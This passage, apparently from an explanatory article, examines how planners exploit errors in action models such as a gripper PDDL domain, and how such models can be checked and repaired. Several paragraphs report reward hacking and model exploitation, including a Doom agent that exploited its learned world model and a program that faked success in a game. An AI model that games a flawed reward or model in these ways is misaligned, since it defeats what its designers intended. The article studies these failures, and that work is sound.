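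Successful runs aren't good evidence that an action model is correct. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), which studied domains written by a language model, found wrong preconditions and effects even in trials that had succeeded, because the plans never exposed the errors.

Suppose a robot has completed 300 plans without a failure. If each plan had an independent 1% chance of failing, 300 straight successes would still occur about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$), so we can't confidently rule out a 1% failure rate. This estimate also applies only to plans like those 300. A new goal can lead the planner to actions, or combinations of actions, that no earlier plan used.

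## Why do planners make use of a model's mistakes?

A planner searches for a plan that is short or minimizes some other objective, and a plan is often short because the model is missing a precondition. The first plan it returns can therefore rely on an error that random testing would almost never encounter.

### The robot that carries everything at once

Suppose the author of the gripper domain leaves `(free)` out of the preconditions of `pick`. The shortest plan for two balls now has five steps:

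1. pick(ball1, A)
2. pick(ball2, A)
3. move(A, B)
4. drop(ball1, B)
5. drop(ball2, B)

The validator accepts this plan, but the real robot fails at step 2, because its only gripper is already holding ball 1.

With $n$ balls, the correct model needs $n$ picks, $n$ drops and $2n-1$ moves, which makes $4n-1$ steps. In the faulty model, the robot picks up all the balls, crosses once and puts them down, which takes $2n+1$ steps. The plan shrinks from 39 steps to 21 for ten balls, and from 399 to 201 for a hundred. All the steps saved are moves between the rooms, which the robot needs only because it can hold one ball at a time. Most preconditions similarly take extra steps to satisfy, so leaving one out tends to shorten the plan.

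The domain has just six preconditions, so we can delete each in turn and see what a planner that minimises length would return.

| Deleted precondition | Shortest plan, $n$ balls | Two balls | What the model now allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $4n-1$ | 7 | |
| `free` in `pick` | $2n+1$ | 5 | holding several balls |
| `at` in `pick` | $2n+1$ | 5 | picking up a ball in a room where it isn't |
| `robot-at` in `pick` | $2n+1$ | 5 | picking up a ball from the next room |
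| `holding` in `drop` | $n+1$ | 3 | putting down a ball that the robot never picked up |
| `robot-at` in `drop` | $2n$ | 4 | putting a ball down in the next room |
| `robot-at` in `move` | $4n-1$ | 7 | "moving" from B to A while already in A |

Five of the six deletions give the planner a spurious plan for the two-ball problem. The sixth does no harm in a building with two rooms, as long as we leave out moves from a room to itself. But if the building has a third room C, the robot in room A can apply move(C, B). This adds room B to the robot's position and deletes room C, where the robot never was, so in the model the robot is in both A and B. It can then carry both balls across in four more steps without moving again.

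### Why the cheapest plan is suspect

Let $M$ be a correct model and $M'$ the same model with one precondition deleted. Any plan that is valid in $M$ is also valid in $M'$, because the effects are the same in both models, so the plan passes through the same states and each step still meets the remaining preconditions. Deleting a precondition therefore never removes a valid plan, but it can add new ones.

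Let $c^*$ be the cost of the cheapest plan in $M$. If $M'$ accepts a spurious plan that costs less than $c^*$, a planner that minimises cost will return a plan that costs less than $c^*$, which must be spurious because no real plan costs less than $c^*$. If every spurious plan costs more than $c^*$, the planner returns a real plan despite the error. If the cheapest spurious plan costs exactly $c^*$, the outcome depends on how the planner breaks ties.

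An unnecessary precondition only rules out plans, which the model's author may notice when the planner finds no plan or only an inefficient one. If a model has equal numbers of restrictive and permissive errors, the planner never returns the plans that the restrictive errors forbid, and it favors those that the permissive errors make more efficient in the model.

Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, encountered this asymmetry in an almost identical gripper domain. They deleted `free` from the preconditions of `pick` and from the add effects of `drop`, then ran a repair program that uses only plans known to succeed. It found nothing to repair, because every plan that solved the correct domain also solved the faulty one. Their method, which also uses spurious plans, recovered both deletions.

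A planner can select strongly for plans that work only because of a mistake in the model. In the two-ball problem, the ten concrete actions can form 1,111,110 sequences of one to six steps, and none of them solves the problem in the correct model. With `free` missing from `pick`, eight of them count as solutions. Four are versions of the five-step plan with the balls in different orders, and the other four add an unnecessary drive back to room A. Trying sequences at random would take about 139,000 attempts on average to find one of the eight, while a planner that minimises length returns one every time.

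### The optimizer's curse

A similar effect occurs when planners compare estimates, such as the time a route will take. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

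To see why, let option $i$ have true value $\mu_i$ and an estimate $V_i$ whose average is $\mu_i$. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is really best. By the way we chose $i^*$, $V_{i^*} \geq V_j$. Taking averages,

$E[V_{i^*}] \geq E[V_j] = \mu_j \geq E[\mu_{i^*}]$.

So the average estimate of the chosen option is at least its average true value, and it is strictly higher whenever errors in the estimates can change the choice. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap depends only on how many there are:

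| Options compared | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate, in standard deviations of the error | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Suppose ten delivery routes each take 60 minutes, and estimates of their times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The shortest estimate will average about 52 minutes. With a hundred such routes, it will average about 47.5 minutes, though the delivery will still take 60 minutes.

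The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 standard deviations, and with three standard deviations between them it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper understated them as 0.22 and 0.00 because of a mistake in its simulation model.

The table can't be applied directly to symbolic plans, even though a planner may compare millions of them. One missing precondition affects every plan that uses the action, so the errors are far from independent and the number of plans can't be used as the number of options. The size of the loss also differs, because a route with an overly optimistic estimate still gets the parcel there, only later, while a spurious plan may not reach the goal at all.

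Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst moves each estimate towards what was plausible before the analysis, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. A validator's yes or no leaves nothing to adjust, but the user of a plan can apply the same scepticism to its cost. Suppose ten-ball jobs have always taken around 40 steps, and a new model yields a plan with 21. For illustration, say that one new model in twenty has a permissive error, that such a model gives a surprisingly short plan 80% of the time, and that a correct one does so 1% of the time. The chance that the short plan comes from a faulty model is then

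$\dfrac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.81$.

A user with no idea how long the job should take can't make this check, and will just be pleased with the plan.

### Learned models and simulators

Most of the evidence about planners and wrong models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of these programs first learn a model of their environment, often called a world model, and then practise or plan inside it. Researchers call it model exploitation when the chosen behaviour does well in the model because the model is wrong.

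*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early example. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game *Doom*, in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the modelled monsters from firing, and it could also make half-formed fireballs go out. With the model's randomness at its lowest setting, the agent averaged 2,086 in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 scored by an agent acting at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then added noise to the model to make its flaws harder to exploit. At one setting, the agent scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game. With more noise, the real score fell to 753.

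Simulators written by hand have the same weakness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes, describes Karl Sims's attempt to evolve virtual creatures that swim. His simulator calculated motion with a simple numerical method that was accurate enough for ordinary movement. Some creatures evolved to move in ways the method handled badly, which gave them energy from nowhere and let them swim at unrealistic speeds. Another simulator calculated the motion of small creatures more coarsely to save time, and evolution also found cases that it got wrong.

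*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often planners make use of a model's mistakes. It studied robot-control tasks in which a planner searches a learned world model with the cross-entropy method. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end nearest the goal, and samples again around those, for 30 rounds. After each round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator that served as the real environment.

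On a task where an agent must go through a door to get past a wall, the plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. Of the 122 problems that the plan solved after at least one round, the final plan failed 64. In all 61 problems where a failing final plan could be compared with an earlier successful one, the model rated the failing plan as better. The rating separated failing plans from working ones about as well as chance, so it was also useless as a warning.

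Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found a problem similar to the faulty gripper. They trained a planner inside a fixed world model of a robot arm that has to pick up a cube. In the planner's failures, they found that the model sometimes predicted that a missed grasp would still attach the cube to the arm. They say that better search cannot fix this. After they retrained the model on the planner's failures and the planner on the new model, success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. The retraining made false grasps rarer, but they could not say when the problem would return.

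How far ahead can a program safely plan with a slightly wrong model? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for any action in any state, from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for one that is completely wrong somewhere. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that we are willing to accept the model ranking two courses of action the wrong way round only if at least one of the two gaps, in the model or in reality, is no larger than $\varepsilon$. Then the longest safe horizon, measured as the effective number of steps that count, is

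$H = \frac{1}{2}\left((1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}\right)$.

With $\varepsilon = 1$, an error of 1% gives a horizon of 11 steps, and a horizon of 101 steps requires an error of 0.01%. A classical model with a missing precondition predicts one result with certainty where the world gives another, so $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon is only 2 steps. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the plan always encounters the wrong transition, so a gripper plan longer than two steps can still be trustworthy.

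### Wrong dynamics and wrong goals

A planner can also be given a correct model but a badly worded goal. Suppose the owner of the correct gripper wants the balls out of room A, but writes the goal as "neither ball is on the floor of room A". The shortest plan again has five steps: pick(ball1, A), move(A, B), drop(ball1, B), move(B, A), pick(ball2, A). It ends with the robot in room A, holding ball 2.

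Removing a condition from the goal enlarges the set of valid plans, just as removing a precondition from `pick` does, and a planner that minimises cost will choose a new plan if it has a lower cost than the original ones. The corresponding failure in reinforcement learning is reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

However, the faulty `pick` is easier to detect than the badly worded goal, provided that the robot can stop safely when the second pick fails. The model wrongly predicts that the robot is holding both balls after step 2, and a sensor in the gripper could reveal the mistake. With the badly worded goal, every prediction comes true, so only somebody who knows what the owner wanted can recognize the problem.

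*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation and reward hacking in the same way. Two models of how the world changes are "exploitable" if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) A beats policy B under one model and loses to B under the other. Two reward functions are "hackable" under the same condition. Any case of exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by constructing a suitable second reward function, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, if one reward function rewards pressing a left button and another rewards pressing a right one, they disagree about what is best, but no mistake about where the presses lead could produce that disagreement.

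If the available policies include a continuous range, such as all small adjustments of some policy, then any two models that rank those policies differently will rank some pair in opposite orders, apart from trivial models in which every policy does equally well. The same is true of reward functions. This is less alarming than the paper's title makes it sound, since the reversal may be tiny and a planner may never encounter it. With a finite list of policies, it is always possible, except in degenerate cases, to find an imperfect reward function that never reverses a ranking, but there is no such guarantee for imperfect models.

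Reports of the two failures often look alike. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes from machine learning, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. They separate programs that game a training signal from programs that break the intended limits of their environment. In one example, a program sought out drug-induced hallucinations within a video game to fake success. They also argue that large models trained on internet data still have these problems and can "supercharge" them. Because they chose the cases for being surprising, the collection doesn't show how often such things happen, but it suggests that more capable search makes a given flaw more likely to matter.

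### When the planner misses the error

The proof above covers only planners that minimise cost, and only errors that create a lower-cost plan. The six deletions from the gripper domain have milder effects when there is only one ball to move. The two in `drop` still guarantee a spurious plan, with two steps instead of the correct three. Deleting `at` or `robot-at` from `pick` produces a spurious plan of three steps, which ties with the real one. The missing `free` has no effect, because the robot has only one ball to carry. A warehouse could run single-ball jobs under that model for years without trouble, then have its first failure on a two-ball job.

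Many planners stop at the first plan they find instead of minimising cost, but the way they search can still lead them to use the same errors. The planner FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel described in 2001, estimates how far a state is from the goal by solving a simplified problem in which actions never delete anything. In the simplified gripper problem, the gripper stays free after every pick, so the solution is the spurious five-step plan of picking up both balls, moving once and dropping both. In the faulty domain, each step of this plan reduces the estimated distance by one, from 5 to 0, so a program that always takes an improving step follows it to the end. In the correct domain, the estimate falls to 4 after the first pick but doesn't improve when the robot drives to room B, so the planner has to search.

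FF has also run into a real error in this way, in a model that another program had learned from example plans. *Representation Learning for Classical Planning from Partially Observed Traces* (2019) reports that the learned model of Logistics, a parcel-delivery domain, gave the action of loading a truck an extra effect that turned the loading place into an airport. FF then produced a plan in which a plane flew to the city centre. None of the test problems was solved. A planner that tried actions in a fixed order, with no such guidance, might well have returned a long and clumsy plan that worked.

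Results for learned world models are also mixed. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them, and in two of those six it failed on none. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task in which a two-link arm has to swing itself upright. It attributes this to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step, though the check covered only that task, with 30 test episodes.

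There seems to be no comparable count for classical planners on hand-written domains. The closest is the other experiment by Lin and colleagues, who put random errors, some permissive and some restrictive, into standard benchmark domains and collected spurious plans for 15 of those domains. But they left out every domain that didn't yield both spurious plans and wrongly rejected ones, and they used a search designed to find spurious plans. The results show that such plans exist, sometimes after a single step, but not how often an ordinary planner would return one.

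The missing experiment would be easy to run. Somebody could delete each precondition of each competition domain in turn, run several planners on the altered domains, and use VAL to check the plans against the originals. In the gripper domain with two balls, a planner that minimises plan length produces a spurious plan for five of the six deletions. Larger domains would probably yield a smaller share of spurious plans, because many of their preconditions are irrelevant to any given problem.

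Because a planner tends to use permissive errors in its model, it is also a good tool for finding them. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) describes earlier learning programs that deliberately assumed too little about what an action requires, so that failed plans would reveal errors in their models. The paper's own method makes the opposite assumption because it is meant for cases where the plan has to work the first time.

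## How can a domain model be checked before it is used?

When a planner returns a plan that is valid only because a precondition is missing, someone who knows roughly what a correct plan looks like can spot the mistake before a robot runs into it. Other checks take less effort, and some need only the PDDL files. These file-only checks can show that the parts of a model are consistent with each other, but checking the model against the world requires outside evidence, such as a plan that worked, a constraint that every real gripper obeys, or the result of a trial run.

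### Reading the file

A parser can check the domain file on its own, comparing every name with the declarations at the top and printing a list of errors. If the file declares types, the parser also checks that each argument has the right one. For example, it reports an error for `(at ?x ?b)` where the author meant `(at ?b ?x)`, because `at` takes a ball first and `?x` is a room. A PDDL file lists the language features it needs in a `:requirements` clause, and Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that a parser can check the rest of the file against that list.

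Type checking can't catch a mix-up between two arguments of the same type. Suppose the precondition of `move` reads `(robot-at ?y)` instead of `(robot-at ?x)`, so that the robot must already be in the room it is going to. Both variables are rooms, so the parser accepts the file, but the robot can never leave room A.

Most tools for writing PDDL work at this level. Strobel and Kirsch (2020) compared several of them in *MyPDDL*, though newer versions of the tools may check more.

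| Tool | What it checks or shows |
|---|---|
| PDDL Studio | A parser reports misspelled predicates, arguments of the wrong type and mismatches between the domain and problem files. |
| Visual Studio Code extension | A parser reports errors while the author types, and the tool can draw the resulting plan. |
| planning.domains editor | It colours keywords and variables and runs an online planner, but doesn't report errors in meaning. |
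| itSIMPLE | The author draws diagrams, from which it generates PDDL. It shows what each step of a plan changes. |
| myPDDL | It colours only correct code, so that slips stand out, and draws a diagram of the types. |

GIPO, an older tool by Ron Simpson, Diane Kitchin and Lee McCluskey, checks a little more. Its users list the states that each kind of object can be in, and GIPO checks that every action takes objects from one listed state to another. If a gripper is either free or holding one ball, whoever writes `pick` has to choose which state the gripper starts from, so `(free)` is harder to forget.

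Strobel and Kirsch tested myPDDL's colouring on eight people who had never used PDDL. Each had six minutes to find 17 planted errors in a 54-line file with the colours, and six minutes to do the same in a different file without them. They found 10.3 errors on average with the colours and 7.6 without, or 36% more (p = 0.03). The sample is small, and one participant did worse with the colours. The planted errors were slips such as `n0t` for `not` and `incity` for `in-city`, and none was a missing precondition. Even with every typo corrected, though, one of the files seems to lack a precondition, because its `boil` action names a kettle but doesn't require the agent to have the kettle or be near it.

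Some engineers generate PDDL from models they already have. *Bridging Engineering and AI Planning through Model-Based Knowledge Transformation* (Nabizada, Beers and colleagues, 2025) does this for aircraft assembly, with rules that catch errors, such as two types with the same name, while the engineer edits the model. In its example of a generated action, which assembles a part with a tool, the only precondition is that the tool is available. A real assembly action would presumably also need the part to be there, but a rule about names can't detect the missing precondition.

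### What the actions can reach

Given a problem file as well, a program can find the mistake in `move`. It starts with the set of initial facts, finds every action whose preconditions are all in the set, and adds the facts those actions add, without removing any. It repeats this until the set stops growing. With the faulty `move`, the set grows from four facts to six and stops. The set never contains `robot-at(B)` or either ball's position in room B, and five of the ten actions never apply. The program prints these as unreachable.

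Because the program ignores deletions, it can overestimate what the actions reach. Anything it lists as unreachable really is unreachable, but the list may be incomplete. For example, if `move` has the superfluous precondition `(free)`, the program still finds everything reachable, because `free` stays in the set after a pick. A program can detect that no ball ever leaves its room only by searching the actual states, which is easy here because there are four, but very slow in a large domain.

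Even an exact reachability check doesn't detect a missing precondition, because the check lists only what is unreachable, and removing a precondition can only make more actions applicable.

### Facts that must stay true

A missing precondition often lets the model reach states that make no sense, and an invariant can expose them. An invariant is a property that holds in the initial state and after every sequence of actions. Bercher and colleagues give the example of a truck never being in two places at once, and note that programs can already infer such properties from a model.

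One way to prove an invariant is to count how many facts in a set are true. At the start, exactly one of `free`, `holding(ball1)` and `holding(ball2)` is true.

- `pick` requires `free`, deletes it and adds one `holding` fact, so the count stays at one.
- `drop` requires a `holding` fact, deletes it and adds `free`, so the count stays at one.
- `move` changes none of the three facts.

So the robot holds at most one ball in every reachable state. The argument uses only the definitions of the actions, so it works for any number of balls and rooms.

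If `(free)` is removed from the preconditions of `pick`, nothing guarantees that `free` is true when `pick` deletes it, and deleting a false fact doesn't lower the count. After pick(ball1, A), `free` is false and the count is one. The action pick(ball2, A) then deletes `free`, which is already false, and adds `holding(ball2)`, so the count becomes two. The proof therefore fails at `pick`, the action that contains the mistake.

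A program that infers invariants from the faulty file produces a shorter list. It prints no warning, since the robot might have two grippers. Somebody has to write down that the real robot holds at most one ball before the program can report that `pick` breaks this rule.

### Test problems with known answers

Another way to add outside evidence is to run the model on problems that somebody has solved separately. The model has a restrictive error if a validator rejects a plan that worked on the real robot, and a permissive error if the validator accepts a plan that failed because of an impossible step. The author can also work out the length of the shortest plan by hand and compare it with the length of the plan the planner returns. In the correct gripper domain, the shortest plan has three steps for one ball and seven for two.

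The next table applies the invariants and the length tests to the six possible missing preconditions and the over-cautious `move`.

| Fault | Invariant that fails | One ball (should be 3) | Two balls (should be 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pick` lacks `free` | The robot holds at most one ball | 3 | 5 |
| `pick` lacks `at` | A ball is in one place | 3 | 5 |
| `pick` lacks `robot-at` | none | 3 | 5 |
| `drop` lacks `holding` | A ball is in one place | 2 | 3 |
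| `drop` lacks `robot-at` | none | 2 | 4 |
| `move` lacks `robot-at` | The robot is in one room (if there are three rooms) | 3 | 7 |
| `move` also requires `free` | none | no plan | no plan |

The one-ball test misses four of the seven faults. The two-ball test misses only the `move` that lacks `robot-at`, and a test with a third room would catch that fault with a five-step plan. The invariants miss the overly restrictive `move` and the two faults that let the robot handle a ball in another room. With either of those two faults, every state the model reaches is normal, but the robot can get there by an impossible step.

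It's easy to choose good tests for a known fault, but someone writing a domain model doesn't know its faults in advance. Like the testers of Remote Agent's planner, they may also have no established way to measure how much their tests cover. *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, by Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, proposed measuring coverage against the requirements. The model's writer states each requirement in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually". PDVer then derives test cases that exercise the requirement's individual conditions and turns them into extra goals for a planner. Raimondi and colleagues tried it on the Rovers domain from the planning competition.

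Good test coverage doesn't help if the requirement is too weak. Suppose the requirement is "the gripper is always free or holding a ball". Covering its two conditions takes one test with an empty gripper and one with a held ball. The `pick` that lacks `free` passes both tests, and the requirement is true in every state this version of `pick` can reach, including those with two balls in the gripper.

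### Searching every state

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. It either confirms that a given property always holds or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks the property. In 1998, John Penix, Charles Pecheur and Klaus Havelund tried model checking on models for HSTS, a NASA planning system. They first had to translate the models into the languages of existing model checkers. A mistake in such a translation can hide a mistake in the domain model or make the checker report one that isn't there.

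Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, argue that this kind of check often produces counterexamples that don't matter, because no planner would return them as plans. In one earlier study, a planner had to schedule five activities that each produced a block of data, with a buffer that held four. The model checker found a schedule that ran both buffer-emptying activities at the start, when the buffer was already empty, and so had no room for the fifth block. A planner would discard this schedule because it doesn't reach the goal. Shrinah and Eder warn that modellers who try to remove such counterexamples may restrict the domain unnecessarily.

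Their remedy is to include the goal. If $p$ is the safety property, $g$ the goal and $F$ means "at some point", the model checker tests

$\neg(F \neg p \wedge F g)$,

which means that no sequence of actions both breaks $p$ and reaches $g$. They also block all actions once the goal holds, so that a violation counts only if it comes first. They tried this on a competition domain in which a diver has to photograph an underwater cave, with the property that the diver never runs out of air away from the entrance.

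| What the check included | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The safety property alone | The diver enters with one tank, swims into the cave and can't get back. |
| The property and the photograph | The diver takes the photograph and then can't get back. |
| The property, the photograph and the return to the surface | The diver completes the dive safely, goes back in and gets stuck. |
| The same, with all actions blocked once the goal holds | none |

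All four results come from the model checker Spin. Shrinah and Eder also ran every check except the one in the third row with a planner, which searched for a plan that would break the property and gave the same results. They acknowledge that the Spin results depend on their translation from PDDL, which they had not verified. Each result covers only one goal and one starting state.

The goal constraint suits the diver example, but it can hide modelling errors. A real diver can swim into a cave with too little air, so a model that allows this is accurate, and the only question is whether a plan would do it. A robot with one gripper can't hold two balls, so any action sequence that ends with two balls in the gripper exposes a modelling error, whatever the goal. Suppose `pick` lacks the `free` precondition and the goal is to have ball 1 in room B. By Shrinah and Eder's definition, a plan that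 also picks up ball 2 isn't a valid counterexample, because the plan still works without that step. (The formula above doesn't exclude such a plan by itself.) A check that follows the definition would therefore pass the domain, and the robot would fail on its first two-ball job. It is safer to check facts about the world without a goal and to add the goal only for rules about how a plan should behave.

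The number of states limits how large a problem a model checker can handle. The gripper domain with $n$ balls has $2^n(n+2)$ reachable states, which is 16 for two balls, 12,288 for ten and about 23 million for twenty. In one experiment, Shrinah and Eder limited an artificial model to about a million states so that the search would fit into ten gigabytes of memory. Small problems are often enough. For example, checking a problem with two balls reveals the error in the `pick` that lacks `free`, although checking one with a single ball doesn't. The counting proof covers every number of balls, but it works only for properties of a simple form.

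### Comparing two models

If a trusted model of the same domain exists, a program can compare the new model with it. This is useful when a program has learned the new model from example plans, or when somebody has rewritten an old model to make planning faster.

*D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) checks whether two domain models are functionally equivalent, meaning that, after a suitable renaming of predicates, they can solve the same problems for any set of objects. It takes two domain files and first removes redundant actions. Suppose one gripper model has the actions `pick`, `move` and `drop`, plus a `transfer` action that takes a ball to another room in a single step. A planner finds that the first three actions together have the same effect as `transfer`, so D-VAL removes `transfer`. A constraint solver then looks for a one-to-one match between the two models' predicates that also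 makes the remaining actions match.

Shrinah and colleagues ran D-VAL on 75 pairs of models built from 13 competition domains, and each comparison took less than 43 seconds. The method can't prove that two models differ if either has actions with the same effects, such as a lift's `up` and `down`. Four of the 13 domains had such actions. Both models must have the same number of predicates, and D-VAL handles only a basic part of PDDL. For instance, it assumes that an action requires every fact it deletes, so it doesn't cover the `pick` that lacks the precondition `free`.

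Functional equivalence also doesn't guarantee that a model's plans will work. In the version of the gripper domain where `drop` lacks the `robot-at` precondition, the robot can put a ball down in the next room without going there. The correct model can reach the same state by having the robot drive there, drop the ball and drive back. As long as the robot starts in some room, the two models therefore solve exactly the same problems, but the faulty one yields plans that fail. Shrinah and colleagues' definition does distinguish the two models, but only because it includes starting states in which the robot isn't in any room. An older definition by Shoeeb and McCluskey also requires the two models to accept the same plans, which is the property a plan certificate depends on.

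### Scoring a model

In 2017, McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati proposed five criteria for a good model: accuracy, consistency, completeness, adequacy and operationality. A model is accurate if its statements are true when interpreted as the requirements intend. Roughly, it is consistent if it doesn't contradict itself, complete if it yields the plans it should, adequate if its language can express what matters, and operational if a planner can solve problems with it in reasonable time. Software can test consistency and operationality fairly directly. Shrinah and colleagues point out that a check of accuracy can only be as formal as the requirements, which people often write in ordinary prose.

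Human judges have compared models at ICKEPS, a competition in knowledge engineering for planning. According to Bercher and colleagues, its organisers used measures such as correctness and readability, along with counts of elements such as predicates and their arguments. Dold notes in *Planning Domain Modelling Competition* that the 2016 contest favoured models that made planning easier. He proposes a competition that would reward models with few auxiliary actions or tricks, but accepts that the grading would remain partly subjective.

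Stern, Lamanna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, proposed three groups of measures for models that programs learn from example runs.

- **Similarity to a reference model.** Precision is the share of the learned preconditions that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's preconditions that the program learned. The same measures apply to effects.
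- **Predictions.** In a set of test states, how often does the model correctly predict whether an action is possible and what it changes? Low precision means that the model allows impossible actions, and low recall means that it forbids possible ones.
- **Problem solving.** A planner uses the learned model on test problems. The solving ratio is the share of problems for which its plan works, and the false-plan ratio is the share for which it finds a plan that fails.

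They tested four learning programs on 20 competition domains. The next table shows some results for two of the programs, OffLAM and SAM. In the table, "similarity" means the precision of the learned preconditions.

| Domain | Program | Similarity | Possible actions: precision | Possible actions: recall | Problems solved | False plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | OffLAM | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
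| Childsnack | SAM | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 100% | 0% |
| Goldminer | OffLAM | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Goldminer | SAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 100% | 0% |
| TPP | SAM | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0% | 0% |

In Childsnack, OffLAM's model looked almost identical to the reference, but it lacked one precondition and every plan failed. SAM's model scored much lower on similarity, but the planner solved every problem with it. In TPP, SAM's model had so many unnecessary preconditions that the planner solved no problems, but it also produced no false plans.

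Testing a model on recorded data can miss errors that matter for planning. In Goldminer, OffLAM's model had a perfect score, to two decimals, on predicting which actions were possible and what they would change in states from 100 test runs. It still produced only false plans, because it lacked a delete effect that never appeared in the training runs. Stern and colleagues explain that planners can exploit a model's flaws by choosing plans that lead to states the model gets wrong, so the recorded states may not resemble the ones a plan visits.

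Stern and colleagues' prediction and problem-solving measures require an environment in which to try the actions, though not a reference model. In the benchmark, this environment was the original competition domain, so the scores measure how well one PDDL file reproduces another. For a warehouse, somebody would have to run the plans on the robot. Ruling out even a moderate failure rate would take many more runs than the benchmark's ten or fewer test problems per domain.

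## How can a faulty domain model be corrected from examples?

A plan tried on a real or simulated robot either works or stops at an impossible step. A program can use both kinds of result to search for corrections to the PDDL file. In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin and colleagues define this as the domain repair problem. The program receives a flawed domain model with one or more starting states and goals, a set of plans known to work, and a set of plans known to fail. Each failing plan comes with its failure index, the position of the first impossible action.

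The program may add or remove a fact in any of the four parts of an action: its positive preconditions, negative preconditions, add effects and delete effects. The fact can use only existing predicates and the action's existing parameters. After the repair, every working plan must be valid, and every failing plan must first become impossible at its failure index. The program looks for the fewest changes that achieve this.

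In the gripper domain, `pick` and `drop` can each include four kinds of fact, and `move` can include three. Each kind of fact can go in four places, so there are 44 possible changes, which can be combined in about 17.6 trillion ways.

### Conflicts and hitting sets

To avoid trying all these combinations, Lin and colleagues use conflicts. A conflict is a set of changes of which every correct repair must include at least one. A hitting set contains at least one change from every conflict. The algorithm starts with no conflicts and repeats four steps:

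1. Find a smallest hitting set for the conflicts found so far. At first this is the empty set.
2. Apply its changes to the original model.
3. Test every plan, and return the changes if all the plans come out right.
4. Otherwise, compute a new conflict from each plan that comes out wrong, and go back to step 1.

Every correct repair is a hitting set for all the conflicts, so none can be smaller than the set from step 1. The first set that passes all the tests is therefore as small as possible.

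We can follow the algorithm on one flaw that Lin and colleagues tested, in which the gripper domain lacks `free` in the preconditions of `pick` and in the add effects of `drop`. The correct seven-step plan is known to work, and the five-step plan that picks up both balls before moving is known to fail at step 2. The faulty model accepts both.

In the first round there are no changes to apply, and the failing plan still runs. The algorithm therefore looks for ways to make pick(ball2, A) impossible after pick(ball1, A). It finds seven, all of them changes to `pick`:

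| Change to `pick` | Plan that should stop at step 2 | Plan that should work |
|---|---|---|
| require `free` | stops at step 2 | stops at step 5 |
| delete `robot-at` | stops at step 2 | stops at step 2 |
| require `holding` | stops at step 1 | stops at step 1 |
| require not `at` | stops at step 1 | stops at step 1 |
| require not `robot-at` | stops at step 1 | stops at step 1 |
| require not `free` | stops at step 1 | stops at step 1 |
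| require not `holding` | still runs | works |

(The last change doesn't help by itself. The algorithm lists every absent precondition, in case another change makes it false at the right moment.)

Each of the seven is now a smallest hitting set on its own. Suppose the program tries the first. The seven-step plan stops at step 5, because picking up ball 1 deletes `free` and nothing restores it. This failure gives a conditional conflict. If `pick` requires `free`, the repair must also make `move`, `drop` or `pick` add `free`, or stop `pick` from deleting it.

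None of the seven changes is enough alone, so the program goes on to pairs. Three pairs pass both tests:

- `pick` requires `free`, and `drop` adds it. This is the true repair.
- `pick` requires `free`, and `move` adds it. The gripper then becomes free whenever the robot drives to another room, even with a ball in it.
- `pick` deletes `robot-at`, and `move` no longer requires it. The robot is then nowhere after each pick until it drives somewhere.

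The program may return any of the three, since each has two changes. Both wrong models let the robot pick up ball 1, drive to room B and back, and pick up ball 2 as well. If someone tries this on the robot and reports that it fails at step 4, only the correct pair of changes remains.

Sometimes no repair fits the evidence, and then the algorithm doesn't terminate. This happens, for example, if the robot picks up ball 1 on Monday and fails to pick it up on Tuesday because the ball is wet, but the model has no fact for wetness.

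### Why finding the smallest repair is hard

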